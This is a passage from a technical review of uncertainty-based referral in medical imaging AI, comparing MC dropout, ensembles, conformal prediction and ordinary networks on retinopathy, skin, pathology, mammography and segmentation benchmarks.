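The most uncertain images came mainly from the grades on either side of the boundary between the two classes. These were grades 0 and 1 when the task was to detect any disease, and grades 1 and 2 when it was to detect moderate disease, so the second task's referrals included fewer healthy people. But at a σ threshold of about 0.1, just under a quarter of the images were referred, and their mix of grades was already close to that of the whole test set. Accuracy and AUC kept improving up to at least 50% referral, so σ must also have helped identify errors away from the boundary.

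Leibig and colleagues then looked at patients whose two eyes had different labels. Between 5% and 10% of the images labelled diseased belonged to a patient whose other eye was labelled healthy. A doctor would want to look again at such a patient, and the network tended to refer them too, although it was given only one of the two photographs. With a σ threshold of 0.2, nearly 20% of the referred images came from patients with disagreeing eyes, compared with about 8% of the retained ones. They took this as a sign that σ reflects a doctor's uncertainty. A simpler explanation may be that a patient with disease in only one eye often has early disease, which lies close to the boundary between the two labels anyway.

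Some of the network's confident errors may really be mistakes in the labels. Leibig and colleagues suggest using such cases to find wrong labels.

### How much of the benefit is Bayesian

To test whether sampling was necessary, Leibig and colleagues repeated the referrals using the entropy of the ordinary softmax output as the uncertainty. The gains were smaller than with sampling. For detecting any disease, referring up to about 30% of the images this way gave a lower AUC than referring at random. They also fitted a Gaussian process to the 512 features in the network's last hidden layer. Its AUC was similar to the sampled network's without referral, but lower at every referral rate. This was not a strong test of Gaussian processes, because the preferred fitting method failed to converge and they had to use a cruder one. They concluded that good referral needed Bayesian methods.

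The softmax result is weaker evidence against softmax than it seems, because AUC on the retained images can fall while accuracy rises. Filos and colleagues provide better evidence because they measured accuracy and compared the two scores on the same trained weights. They used the Kaggle images, set the boundary at moderate disease, and trained nine networks for each method from random starting weights. Band and colleagues later repeated the comparison on the same collection with a ResNet-50, a standard image network with about ten times as many parameters. They tried at least 32 settings for each method.

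The table shows both sets of results at a referral rate of 50%. The last column is the share of the network's errors that were in the referred half, which would be 50% for random referral.

| Study and method | Accuracy, no referral | Accuracy, 50% referred | Fall in error rate | Errors referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filos and colleagues, ordinary network | 84.2% | 86.1% | 12% | 56% |
| Filos and colleagues, MFVI | 84.3% | 88.1% | 24% | 62% |
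| Filos and colleagues, deep ensemble | 84.6% | 89.9% | 34% | 67% |
| Filos and colleagues, MC dropout | 84.5% | 91.3% | 44% | 72% |
| Band and colleagues, ordinary network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 64% | 82% |
| Band and colleagues, MFVI | 85.7% | 94.5% | 62% | 81% |
| Band and colleagues, deep ensemble | 90.3% | 97.2% | 71% | 86% |
| Band and colleagues, MC dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 71% | 86% |

In the earlier study, the softmax output was barely better than chance at finding errors, and sampling made a large difference. In the later one, the ordinary network made 114 errors per 1,000 images, and its referrals caught 82% of them, leaving about 20 unchecked. MC dropout made 91 errors, and its referrals caught 86%, leaving about 13. If its referrals had caught only 82%, about 16 would have remained. MC dropout therefore left about seven fewer errors unchecked, roughly four because of better diagnosis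 and three because of better ranking.

Tuning is one likely reason the ordinary network did so much better in the later study. Filos and colleagues had to give it the settings they had chosen for MC dropout so that they could compare the two scores on the same weights. Band and colleagues tuned each method separately. Jaskari and colleagues also found an ordinary network's uncertainty surprisingly good, which they credit to strong regularisation from dropout and weight decay during training. Referring half of the EyePACS images raised the AUC from 0.950 to 0.974 for their ordinary network and from 0.957 to 0.984 for MC dropout.

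These results do not support the claim that referral needs a Bayesian network. Sampling helps a lot when the softmax output is poor, and a little when the network is well regularised and tuned. MC dropout was still the best single network in both benchmarks, and an ensemble of MC dropout networks did slightly better, reaching 92.4% in the earlier study and 97.8% in the later one. MFVI was disappointing in both, although it had ranked above MC dropout in comparisons on small tables of data. Filos and colleagues warn that such comparisons had misled researchers about which methods to develop. Their own test may have put MFVI at a disadvantage, because they shrank its network to offset the extra parameters.

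A referral rate of 50% is convenient for comparing methods, but a clinic's experts would still have to read half of the images. Band and colleagues suggest planning with the whole curve of accuracy against referral rate. A clinic that needs 95% accuracy can look up the lowest referral rate that achieves it, and a clinic whose experts can read 20% of the images can look up the accuracy it would get.

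### Severe disease that was missing from training

Severe retinopathy is rare, so a network may have few examples to learn from. Band and colleagues studied an extreme version of this problem by training networks only on images with grades 0 to 2 (33,545 in total) and testing them on 3,524 images of severe or proliferative disease. Because every test image shows a diseased eye, AUC is undefined and accuracy is the share of severe cases that the network detects, so a network that called every eye diseased would score 100%.

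Without referral, MC dropout detected 86.4% of the severe cases and the ordinary network 74.4%. After each referred half of the images, the figures were 99.5% and 93.2%. MC dropout missed about 480 severe cases before referral and about 9 after, while the ordinary network missed about 900 before and about 120 after. The gap is much larger than on familiar grades, and Band and colleagues take it as evidence that epistemic uncertainty matters. But other methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty did no better than the ordinary network. After referral, a deep ensemble reached 89.8% and MFVI 86.7%. Many of the cases MFVI missed had low uncertainty, so they would not have been referred to an expert.

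The 99.5% also depends on choosing the most uncertain half from the severe cases alone, whereas a real clinic would have to divide its experts' time among cases of all grades. Band and colleagues found that, with MC dropout, a severe image had higher predictive entropy than an image with a familiar grade only 35% of the time. A clinic that referred the most uncertain half of all its images would therefore probably refer fewer than half of the severe ones. Most of the severe images it didn't refer would be confidently and correctly diagnosed as diseased, but more of the 480 missed cases might go unreferred than the benchmark suggests.

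### Missed disease and the decision threshold

A clinic can also reduce missed disease without an uncertainty estimate, by lowering the predicted probability at which it calls an eye diseased. Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, compared this approach with using uncertainty estimates. RETFound is a large network that learned general features from unlabelled retinal photographs. Mardhani left it unchanged and trained several Bayesian and non-Bayesian versions of a small final layer on top.

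The main test used 366 images from APTOS, an Indian collection, and 154 of them showed moderate or worse disease. With an ordinary softmax layer, the system missed 17 diseased eyes and raised 27 false alarms. The best version used an approximate Gaussian process as its final layer, designed to be less certain about images whose features are far from those in the training data. It missed 3 diseased eyes and raised 30 false alarms. Mardhani then referred the 73 images with the highest predictive entropy, 20% of the total. On the remaining 293 images, the system missed no diseased eyes and raised 14 false alarms.

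Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 in the same system also left no missed cases, but it produced 67 false alarms. About the same number of images would need human attention either way, since the lower threshold marks 221 eyes as diseased, while referral marks 143 and sends another 73 to a reader, or 216 in total. But with referral, the reader could clear the 48 healthy eyes among those 73 from the photograph alone, without calling the patients in to see a specialist.

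The system missed none of the 129 diseased eyes, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%. Mardhani also reports these results for validation images. If the same images were used to choose the best version of the system, as is usual, the results overstate its performance.

The results were weaker on DDR, a larger collection, where Mardhani trained new final layers and tested them on 1,878 images. The Bayesian layer missed 129 diseased eyes and raised 307 false alarms, while the softmax layer missed 188 and raised 199. Referring the 20% of images with the highest entropy left 72 missed cases, and using mutual information instead left 83. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch every case would have raised false alarms for 928 of the 1,034 healthy eyes with softmax, and 979 with the Bayesian layer. Mardhani did not report referral results for the softmax layer on DDR, so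 it is unclear how much the Bayesian layer contributed. The system trained on APTOS failed when Mardhani applied it to DDR without retraining, and Band and colleagues likewise found that referral could make results worse on images from another country.

### Hospital images and all five grades

Competition images may not resemble those a hospital collects routinely. Jaskari and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary network and nine approximate Bayesian versions on 39,482 images from a Finnish hospital district and tested them on another 11,285. On the two-class task, referring half the images raised AUC from 0.969 to 0.980 for the ordinary network and to 0.986 for MC dropout. Three of the nine Bayesian versions improved very little or got slightly worse.

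The picture changed when the networks had to give the exact grade. For this task, researchers usually measure agreement with the quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises an error by the square of its distance in grades:

κ = 1 − Σᵢⱼ (i − j)² Cᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Here Cᵢⱼ is the number of images with predicted grade i and true grade j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the predictions were independent of the labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. When Jaskari and colleagues referred images by predictive entropy, kappa on the remaining hospital images fell for nearly every method, which they call "extremely concerning".

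They then designed a different uncertainty score, QWK-Risk. It starts from the table of predicted and true grades on validation images, adds one imaginary case with predicted grade j and true grade i, and recalculates kappa. The score averages the result over all pairs of grades, using the network's own probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, and reverses the sign:

risk(x) = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pⱼ κ(C with one case added at j, i)

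The table gives kappa, multiplied by 100, on the retained hospital images.

| Network | Referral score | No referral | 30% referred | 50% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Entropy | 81.0 | 76.0 | 70.9 |
| MC dropout | Entropy | 80.3 | 75.3 | 72.1 |
| Ordinary | QWK-Risk | 81.0 | 87.9 | 89.4 |
| MC dropout | QWK-Risk | 80.3 | 87.1 | 88.6 |

Changing the uncertainty score made far more difference than making the network Bayesian. Entropy ignores the order of the grades, so it is the same whether the probability is split between grades 0 and 1 or split in the same proportions between 0 and 4, even though confusing 0 with 4 lowers kappa much more.

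Some of the difference may come from kappa itself, however. Kappa depends on how widely the grades are spread, and it tends to fall when most of the retained eyes are healthy, even if few of the diagnoses are wrong. QWK-Risk pushes the other way. With a large validation set, adding one case changes kappa roughly in proportion to

(1 − κ) × ((i − m)² + (j − m)²) − (i − j)²

where m is the average grade. Suppose κ is 0.8 and m is 0.4, close to the Finnish figures. An eye that is certainly healthy scores 0.06, while an eye whose probability is evenly split between grades 3 and 4 scores 3.4. QWK-Risk refers the lowest scores first, so the healthy eye would go to the expert before the uncertain severe one. This is good for kappa but a strange use of an expert's time, and results for missed disease would be a better guide to whether the new score helps patients.

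Hospital labels can also be unreliable. Jaskari and colleagues note that no grading scheme covers already treated eyes, so doctors may grade them inconsistently. When a photograph is poor, the grade may partly reflect what the grader expects from the patient's age or type of diabetes.

### Calibration

A network is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often disease occurs, so that about 80% of the eyes given a 0.8 probability of disease are diseased. *Role of calibration in uncertainty-based referral for deep learning* (2023) compared several network designs, uncertainty methods and training set sizes on retinopathy data. Referral worked much better with well-calibrated models, and recalibrating a network after training helped identify images that were hard to classify.

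It is not obvious why recalibration should help. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides every softmax score by the same constant. In a two-class task with a single output, this does not change how the cases are ranked, so the same images go to the expert. In Mardhani's test on APTOS, temperature scaling nearly halved the calibration error of the softmax layer but left the 17 missed cases and 27 false alarms unchanged. Recalibration can change the ranking when there are more than two classes, or when it comes before the averaging of sampled outputs. The link between calibration and referral may also be partly indirect, since a network that has overfitted its training data is likely to be poorly calibrated and to rank cases poorly.

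A poorly calibrated model can still rank images usefully by confidence. In *CalibCause* (2026), a framework for grading retinopathy, all the models were overconfident before recalibration, with average gaps between confidence and accuracy of 0.17 to 0.27. One model's accuracy rose from 86.5% on all images to 92.3% on the 80% with the highest confidence, so the referred fifth contained more than half of its errors. Another model improved less, from 84.9% to 88.3%.

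Calibration matters more directly when a clinic fixes the threshold γ instead of the referral rate. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports that when a Bayesian network was trained on only 25% of the available retinopathy data, its uncertainty rose substantially for both correct and incorrect predictions. With a fixed γ, such a network would send many more correctly diagnosed patients to the expert. Training with an additional loss term that links confidence to correctness made the uncertainties more reliable when data were scarce.

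### Doubtful images in current products

Automated screening is already on the market. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* lists three systems with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval and several more with European clearance, but cautions that clearance does not guarantee readiness for everyday use. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, gives a diagnosis only if the photographs are good enough. It then advises the patient either to see an eye specialist or to return for screening in 12 months. It has no separate result for a clear photograph whose diagnosis is uncertain.

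A quality check and an uncertainty score can pick out different images. A sharp photograph of borderline disease passes a quality check but should have a high σ. A network may also give a confident answer for a photograph too blurred for any doctor to grade. About 10% of the Kaggle photographs were reportedly ungradable by UK standards. Leibig and colleagues point out that their method improved results on this collection without quality labels, but they could not say how many of the images it referred were ungradable. Replacing a quality check with an uncertainty threshold would be risky until someone measures that overlap.

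## Referral in radiology, pathology and dermatology

A network can process a whole photograph of a retina or skin lesion at once, so each image gets one diagnosis and one uncertainty. A pathology slide is far too large for this, so software cuts it into thousands of tiles, each with its own uncertainty, and the designer has to decide how to combine these into one answer for the patient. When a network outlines a lesion or a blood vessel, every pixel has an uncertainty. In each referral experiment below, researchers simulated the referrals on stored images and sent no cases to clinicians.

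### Skin lesions

In *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Mobiny, Singh and Nguyen (2019) trained three standard networks on 80% of the images in HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 magnified photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, and tested them on the rest. They used predictive entropy under MC dropout as the referral score.

Averaging the dropout passes improved the diagnoses before any referral. Accuracy rose by 1.39 percentage points for VGG-16, 1.92 for ResNet-50 and 2.24 for DenseNet-169, the best of the three, which went from 81.35% to 83.59% with ten passes. Referral then added a larger gain. When Mobiny and colleagues set aside the most uncertain 25% of images, DenseNet-169 was right on 90% of the rest, and at 40% referral it was right on 95%. (The paper's discussion gives lower referral rates for the same two accuracies, but the rates in its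 results section fit its other figures better.)

The averaged network makes 164 errors per 1,000 images. Referring 250 images leaves about 75 errors among the rest, compared with 123 under random referral. Referring 400 leaves about 30, compared with 98.

Mobiny and colleagues estimated the combined accuracy of the network and a dermatologist by assuming that dermatologists are right 60% to 80% of the time, a range from earlier studies of beginners and experts. If the dermatologist is right 80% of the time and about 35% of images are referred, the team would be right almost 90% of the time, better than either alone. Referral made the results worse when the dermatologist was assumed to be right only 60% of the time. The network gets about 89 of the 250 most uncertain images wrong, so referring them improves accuracy only if the dermatologist is right on more than about 64% of them.

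Averaging did not significantly improve the diagnosis of melanoma, the most dangerous of the seven lesions. Referral did not help either, because the network's uncertainty was not reliably higher when it got a melanoma wrong than when it got one right. The 95% accuracy on retained images is therefore a poor guide to how many melanomas the system would miss. The experiment also used random referral as its baseline, so it does not show whether the entropy of a single softmax output would have ranked the images as well.

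### Conformal prediction on skin images

Conformal prediction is an alternative to Bayesian sampling that returns a set of possible labels instead of an uncertainty. It needs a trained network and some labelled calibration images that were not used to train it. Each calibration image gets a score that is high when the network's output fits the true label badly. For sets that include the true label 90% of the time, the threshold with 1,000 calibration images is the 901st smallest score. The set for a new image contains every label that scores no higher than this threshold. If new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, the set will contain the true label at least 90% of the time on average. This holds however bad the network is, but a bad network will produce large sets. A clinic could refer every image whose set has more than one label.

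*Empirical Validation of Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Skin Lesions Classification* (Fayyad, Alijani and Najjaran, 2023) compared this method with MC dropout and evidential deep learning, which trains a network to output a distribution over class probabilities in one pass. The study tested whether each method gave higher uncertainty to wrong diagnoses than to right ones. The table shows the results on 1,103 HAM10000 images. The last column is the difference between the two groups' mean uncertainties, divided by the typical standard deviation within each group.

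| Method | Accuracy | Mean uncertainty, right | Mean uncertainty, wrong | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 85.8% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 2.3 |
| Evidential | 85.7% | 0.19 | 0.51 | 1.6 |
| Conformal | 86.7% | 0.40 | 0.79 | 1.6 |

Fayyad and colleagues concluded that conformal prediction was best, largely because it consistently gave wrong diagnoses high uncertainty values. But the three methods measure uncertainty on different scales, and a referral rule depends only on the order of the cases. Relative to the spread of each method's values, the gap between right and wrong diagnoses was largest for MC dropout on HAM10000. On Dermofit, a smaller collection of skin images, it was largest for the evidential method, at 1.6, compared with 1.2 for MC dropout and 1.1 for conformal prediction. A referral curve would compare the methods better than either calculation, but the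 study does not include one.

The conformal sets were also large, averaging 2.8 of the seven possible labels for correctly diagnosed images and 5.5 for misdiagnosed ones, so referring every image whose set had more than one label would probably send a great many to the dermatologist. A variant that penalises large sets reduced the averages to 1.2 and 2.4. Fayyad and colleagues also applied the HAM10000 networks to Dermofit images without retraining. This part of the comparison is unusable because they write that conformal prediction gave high uncertainty on all of these unfamiliar images, but their table lists its average uncertainty as 0.08, compared with 0.86 for MC dropout.

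### From thousands of tiles to one patient

In *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to distinguish the two main types of non-small-cell lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, which need different treatment. They used 941 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public American collection. A typical training slide yielded about 1,000 tiles, each 0.3 millimetres wide.

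1. Run each tile through the network 30 times with dropout on, and record the mean prediction and the standard deviation σ.
2. Discard every tile whose σ reaches a tile threshold.
3. Average the predictions of the remaining tiles to get the slide's diagnosis, and average their σ to get its uncertainty.
4. If the slide's uncertainty reaches a second threshold, give no confident diagnosis.

The second step is important because many tiles contain little or no tumour. Suppose a prediction of 0 stands for adenocarcinoma and 1 for squamous cell carcinoma. In a slide with 1,000 tiles, 600 show normal lung and get uncertain predictions near 0.5, while 400 show clear adenocarcinoma and get 0.05. The average over all tiles is about 0.32, but the average over the confident tiles is 0.05. Two pathologists reviewed samples of low-confidence tiles and found that one group showed tumours with ambiguous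 features and another was mostly harmless background tissue.

Each threshold is the value that maximises Youden's index,

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Here sensitivity is the share of wrong predictions with uncertainty above the threshold, and specificity is the share of correct predictions with uncertainty below it. Dolezal and colleagues calculated the thresholds from the training slides alone. They split these slides into five parts and found the best thresholds on each part with a network trained on the other four. They then kept the lowest tile threshold, which excludes the most tiles, and the highest slide threshold, which excludes the fewest slides. They criticise earlier studies for choosing thresholds by hand after seeing the uncertainties of the validation data, which tends to make the results look better than they would be in use.

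They then applied the fixed thresholds to two outside collections. CPTAC is another public American collection, and the other slides came from the Mayo Clinic.

| Test set | Patients | Accuracy, ordinary network on everyone | Accuracy, confident patients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTAC | 416 | 85.3% | 97.5% |
| Mayo Clinic | 186 | 94.1% | 100% |

About a quarter of predictions in this task were low-confidence, although the share varied with the amount of training data. Between 66% and 100% of CPTAC patients and between 71% and 95% of Mayo patients got a confident diagnosis. If a quarter of the CPTAC patients went to a pathologist, unchecked errors would fall from about 61 to about 8. Some of this improvement may come from discarding tiles, since the ordinary network averaged all of them, but the comparison does not show how much.

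Among the low-confidence patients referred from the CPTAC collection, even the best model had an AUC of only 0.75, so a pathologist had many errors to catch. For those from the Mayo collection, the AUC was 0.94, and many of the referrals would have been unnecessary. A pathologist can also order further tests as well as re-examine the slide. For ambiguous lung tumours, guidelines recommend staining for two proteins, p40 and TTF1, to tell the two types apart.

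Even in this well-defined task, the method's confident predictions were no better than an ordinary network's when one cancer type was ten times as common as the other in the training data. Dolezal and colleagues also tested the method on 4,015 slides of tumours from outside the lung that belonged to neither type. The thresholds rejected 78.5% of them, but the other 862 received confident but wrong diagnoses.

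### Lymphoma and a second hospital

An earlier study had shown that referral can work well on slides from familiar hospitals but fail badly on slides from others. In *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*, Syrykh, Abreu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to distinguish follicular lymphoma from follicular hyperplasia, a benign condition that can look very similar. They had 378 lymph nodes and kept a quarter of them for testing. They averaged the predictions over all of a slide's tiles and used the variance over dropout passes as the measure of uncertainty.

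Without referral, the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99, depending on image resolution. At two resolutions, removing the most uncertain 10% of slides let the network detect every remaining lymphoma with about 2% false alarms. Perfect accuracy required removing 36% of slides with a single uncertainty threshold, but only 23% with a separate threshold for each diagnosis, because uncertainty was generally lower when the network predicted lymphoma. Syrykh and colleagues set these thresholds using the same slides they used to measure the improvement. All the benign slides also came from Toulouse, while the lymphomas came from Toulouse and Dijon. The network may have recognised some lymphomas by Dijon's staining, which would inflate the results.

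In another experiment, Syrykh and colleagues trained only on Toulouse slides and tested on cases that included slides from Dijon. The AUC fell from 1.0 on the Toulouse validation slides to between 0.63 and 0.69. A variance threshold that rejected 10% of the Toulouse slides rejected more than half of the external ones, so uncertainty rose on unfamiliar material. But the network was no more accurate on the external slides it retained than on the whole test set. The hospital could have used the rise in uncertainty to detect a problem, but not to decide which diagnoses to trust.

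### Later work on the same lung slides

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, applied a system called TRUECAM to the same TCGA and CPTAC slides. Like Mardhani's system for retinal images, it uses an approximate Gaussian process as the network's final layer. It also constrains the other layers so that unusual tiles stay far from familiar ones. The network needs only one pass per tile. On CPTAC, before any abstention, it was 4.9% more accurate at the patient level than MC dropout and 7.2% more accurate than an ordinary network.

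TRUECAM also discards ambiguous tiles and applies conformal prediction to each patient. There are only two cancer types, so the system abstains when the prediction set contains both. When Zhang and colleagues set coverage to 95% on TCGA, it abstained on about 15 patients and misdiagnosed fewer than 4, while the ordinary network misdiagnosed 14. The ordinary network's error rate was about 16%, which suggests a test group of roughly 90 patients, about a sixth of whom would go to a pathologist. As in Dolezal and colleagues' comparison, part of the gain comes from a better network and better tile selection. Networks built on large general-purpose pathology models made fewer errors to begin with and needed fewer abstentions.

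The 95% guarantee covers all patients, including those on whom the system abstains by giving both labels, which always include the right one. If it abstains on a sixth of patients, the error rate among the others can therefore be as high as 0.05 / 0.83, or 6%, without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also holds only if new slides resemble the calibration slides, so TRUECAM first tries to screen out unfamiliar ones. A journal version appeared in June 2026 and included cases from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong, according to LabMedica's *Uncertainty-Aware AI Tool Improves Digital Pathology for Cancer Subtyping* (2026).

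### Breast screening with an ordinary confidence score

The largest of these referral studies used no Bayesian estimate. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) used 1.19 million mammography exams from eight sites in Germany's national screening programme. A convolutional network scores each exam for malignancy from 0 to 1. The system classifies exams below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and refers the rest to a radiologist.

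The researchers chose the thresholds on separate validation data. In their main configuration, 97% of cancers scored above the lower threshold and 98% of normal exams scored below the upper one. The percentages in the table's first column describe the lower and upper thresholds in the same way. The table shows results from two sites whose data were not used in training, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams, weighted to match the real screening population.

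| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams correctly cleared by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| Network alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The network alone found fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than the average radiologist, but the main referral configuration did better than either on both measures. It found 26 more of every 1,000 cancers than a radiologist alone and raised about ten fewer false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. It could do so because the network performed much better on the exams it did not refer, with an AUC of 0.982 against 0.951 on all exams. The other two configurations trade sensitivity against false alarms and radiologists' time.

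The simulation used the decisions radiologists had made on each exam, so their accuracy on the referred cases did not have to be assumed, but it assumed that they would accept every confident decision by the network. In the workflow that Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues propose, a radiologist would see a prefilled report for exams the network considers normal, and a warning after reading a suspicious exam as normal. Radiologists might ignore a correct warning or sign a wrong report.

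The data included only cancers found by screening, so the study gives no estimate for cancers that both readers missed and that were found between screening rounds. Vara, a Berlin company, funded the work and employed several of the researchers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) describes how AI has since entered routine use in German screening. Researchers can now observe radiologists' responses instead of assuming them.

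Bayesian estimates appear elsewhere in radiology. *Uncertainty-aware deep-learning model for prediction of supratentorial hematoma expansion* (2024) adapted Dolezal and colleagues' method to head scans, using 100 dropout passes to predict whether bleeding in the brain will spread. Referral may be less useful for this kind of task, since a radiologist viewing the same scan cannot be sure of the outcome either.

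### From uncertain pixels to an image worth reviewing

In segmentation, a network decides for each pixel whether it belongs to a structure such as a skin lesion. Even a good outline has uncertain pixels along its edge, so the presence of uncertainty does not by itself mean that someone should check the image. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimates for Predicting Segmentation Quality*, trained a second network to make that decision. It receives the photograph, the predicted outline and a map of the pixel uncertainties, and predicts the Jaccard index:

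J(A, B) = area of overlap between A and B / total area covered by A or B

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between the predicted lesion, A, and the expert's outline, B. In the ISIC 2017 collection of skin images, a Jaccard index below 0.7 counts as a failure. A clinic could refer every image whose predicted index falls below a chosen value.

DeVries and Taylor trained on 2,000 images and tested on 600. The detection error in the table is the average of the rate of missed failures and the rate of good outlines wrongly flagged, at the best threshold. The AUC is the chance that an acceptable outline gets a higher predicted quality than a failed one.

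| Uncertainty map given to the second network | Detection error | AUC for failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 0.80 |
| Highest softmax probability | 18.4% | 0.88 |
| MC dropout, 20 passes | 18.8% | 0.88 |
| Learned noise variance | 21.3% | 0.86 |

The uncertainty map helped considerably, but the ordinary softmax output worked as well as MC dropout with a twentieth as many forward passes. The learned noise variance, which represents aleatoric uncertainty, was less useful because it often stayed low in areas the network outlined wrongly. Most of the bad outlines with high predicted quality had faulty or careless expert labels. DeVries and Taylor did not report quality at different referral rates, so it is unclear how many images a clinician would need to review.

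Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, focused on the rule that turns an uncertainty map into an action. The task was to trace blood vessels in DRIVE, a collection of 40 retinal photographs, half of them for testing. Maganti estimated uncertainty from 30 dropout passes and also from test-time augmentation, which runs the same network on flipped and rotated copies of an image and measures how much the results differ. There were three rules for deferring pixels to a human:

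- A global threshold defers every pixel whose uncertainty u exceeds a fixed value.
- An adaptive threshold defers the same share of pixels in every image.
- A confidence-aware rule defers pixels with a high value of s = u × (1 − c), where c = 2|p − 0.5| and p is the predicted probability of a vessel.

If two pixels both have u = 0.05, but p is 0.52 for the first and 0.92 for the second, then s is 0.048 for the first and 0.008 for the second. The confidence-aware rule therefore defers the first pixel long before the second.

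| Uncertainty source | Rule | Pixels deferred | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | Global | 33.4% | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| MC dropout | Adaptive | 25.0% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| MC dropout | Confidence-aware | 10.9% | 6.6% | 3.4% |
| Augmentation | Global | 13.2% | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| Augmentation | Adaptive | 25.0% | 6.4% | 1.3% |
| Augmentation | Confidence-aware | 12.1% | 6.4% | 2.9% |

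For MC dropout, the confidence-aware rule achieved a lower error rate than the global threshold while deferring a third as many pixels. The rule also considers how close the predicted probability is to 0.5, which any ordinary network can supply. Maganti did not test closeness to 0.5 alone, although DeVries and Taylor's result had made it the obvious baseline, and treated the ordinary network as having no useful uncertainty. Augmentation's advantage over MC dropout is also uncertain. In the main comparison, the chance that a wrong pixel had higher uncertainty than a right one was 0.88 for augmentation and 0.72 for MC dropout, but a later table gives 0.84 for MC dropout with the same number of passes.

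Maganti also added noise and blur to the images. Segmentation quality is given as the Dice score, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas.

| Added noise and blur | Dice score | Chance that a wrong pixel is more uncertain | Fall in error rate after adaptive deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.77 | 45.6% |
| Mild | 0.52 | 0.65 | 7.9% |
| Strong | 0.19 | 0.66 | 25.0% |

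Even the mild change removed most of the benefit of deferral. On two other collections of retinal photographs, the ranking of pixels scored 0.85 and 0.84, close to the 0.85 on DRIVE, so the outcome depends on how the images change. Maganti recommends checking this measure on a small labelled sample and flagging whole images instead of pixels if it falls below about 0.70.

Flagging whole images may be more practical than deferring individual pixels. The networks worked on images of 512 by 512 pixels, so deferring a quarter of an image leaves about 65,000 pixels to review, many of them scattered along vessel edges. The adaptive rule had the best results in the study, but it defers the same share of every image, so its deferral rate cannot show which images need review. To identify those, a clinic would need a separate image-level score, such as the quality predicted by DeVries and Taylor's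 second network. Maganti's study involved no clinicians and did not measure how long correcting the deferred pixels would take.

### How the gains compare

The networks start from different error rates, so the table compares the percentage fall in unchecked errors, estimated from the published figures. Referring cases at random would produce a fall equal to the referral rate.

| Task | Share referred | Unchecked errors per 1,000 cases, before and after | Fall |
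|---|---|---|---|
| Any retinopathy, Kaggle photographs | 20% | 130 to 80 or fewer | at least 38% |
| Seven skin lesions, Mobiny and colleagues | 25% | 164 to 75 | 54% |
| Seven skin lesions, Mobiny and colleagues | 40% | 164 to 30 | 82% |
| Lung cancer type, CPTAC, Dolezal and colleagues | about 25% | 147 to 19 | 87% |
| Lung cancer type, TCGA, Zhang and colleagues | about 17% | 157 to under 45 | over 71% |

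Lung pathology shows the largest falls in error relative to the number of cases referred. The task has two well-defined answers, and averaging over hundreds of tiles may make the uncertainty of a slide more stable than that of a single photograph. But the lung figures compare an ordinary network with a system that selects tiles as well as referring cases, and in Zhang and colleagues' case also uses a better network. The skin figures compare the same averaged predictions with and without referral, so they isolate the effect of referral better.

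The breast-screening gains of 2.6 points in sensitivity and 1.0 in specificity are smaller than these, but they are harder to achieve because they are measured against a radiologist's performance and the final figures include the radiologist's mistakes on referred exams. The closest equivalent for skin lesions is the team accuracy of almost 90%, which depends on a hypothetical dermatologist. Neither lung cancer study reports how often a pathologist would correctly diagnose the patients that the system sets aside.

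## What happens when the scanner, site or population changes

Most of the referral gains so far came from test images that resembled the training images. A hospital that adopts such a system may have different cameras, patients and readers. Researchers call this mismatch between training data and new data a distribution shift. Referral mostly failed on retinal photographs from India, although it ought to be especially valuable under a distribution shift because the network will probably make more mistakes.

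### American training images and Indian patients

Band and colleagues trained networks on 35,126 EyePACS images from the United States to detect moderate or worse retinopathy, and chose each method's settings using only American images. They then tested the networks on 2,929 images from APTOS, the Indian collection that Mardhani also used. The APTOS images came from different cameras and a different patient population, and were noisier, with blur, dim backgrounds and artefacts around the edge of the retina.

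| Method | AUC, no referral | AUC, 50% referred | AUC, 70% referred | Accuracy, no referral | Accuracy, 50% referred | Accuracy, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.922 | 0.801 | 0.554 | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| MC dropout | 0.940 | 0.874 | 0.653 | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.674 | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| MFVI | 0.914 | 0.938 | 0.930 | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% |

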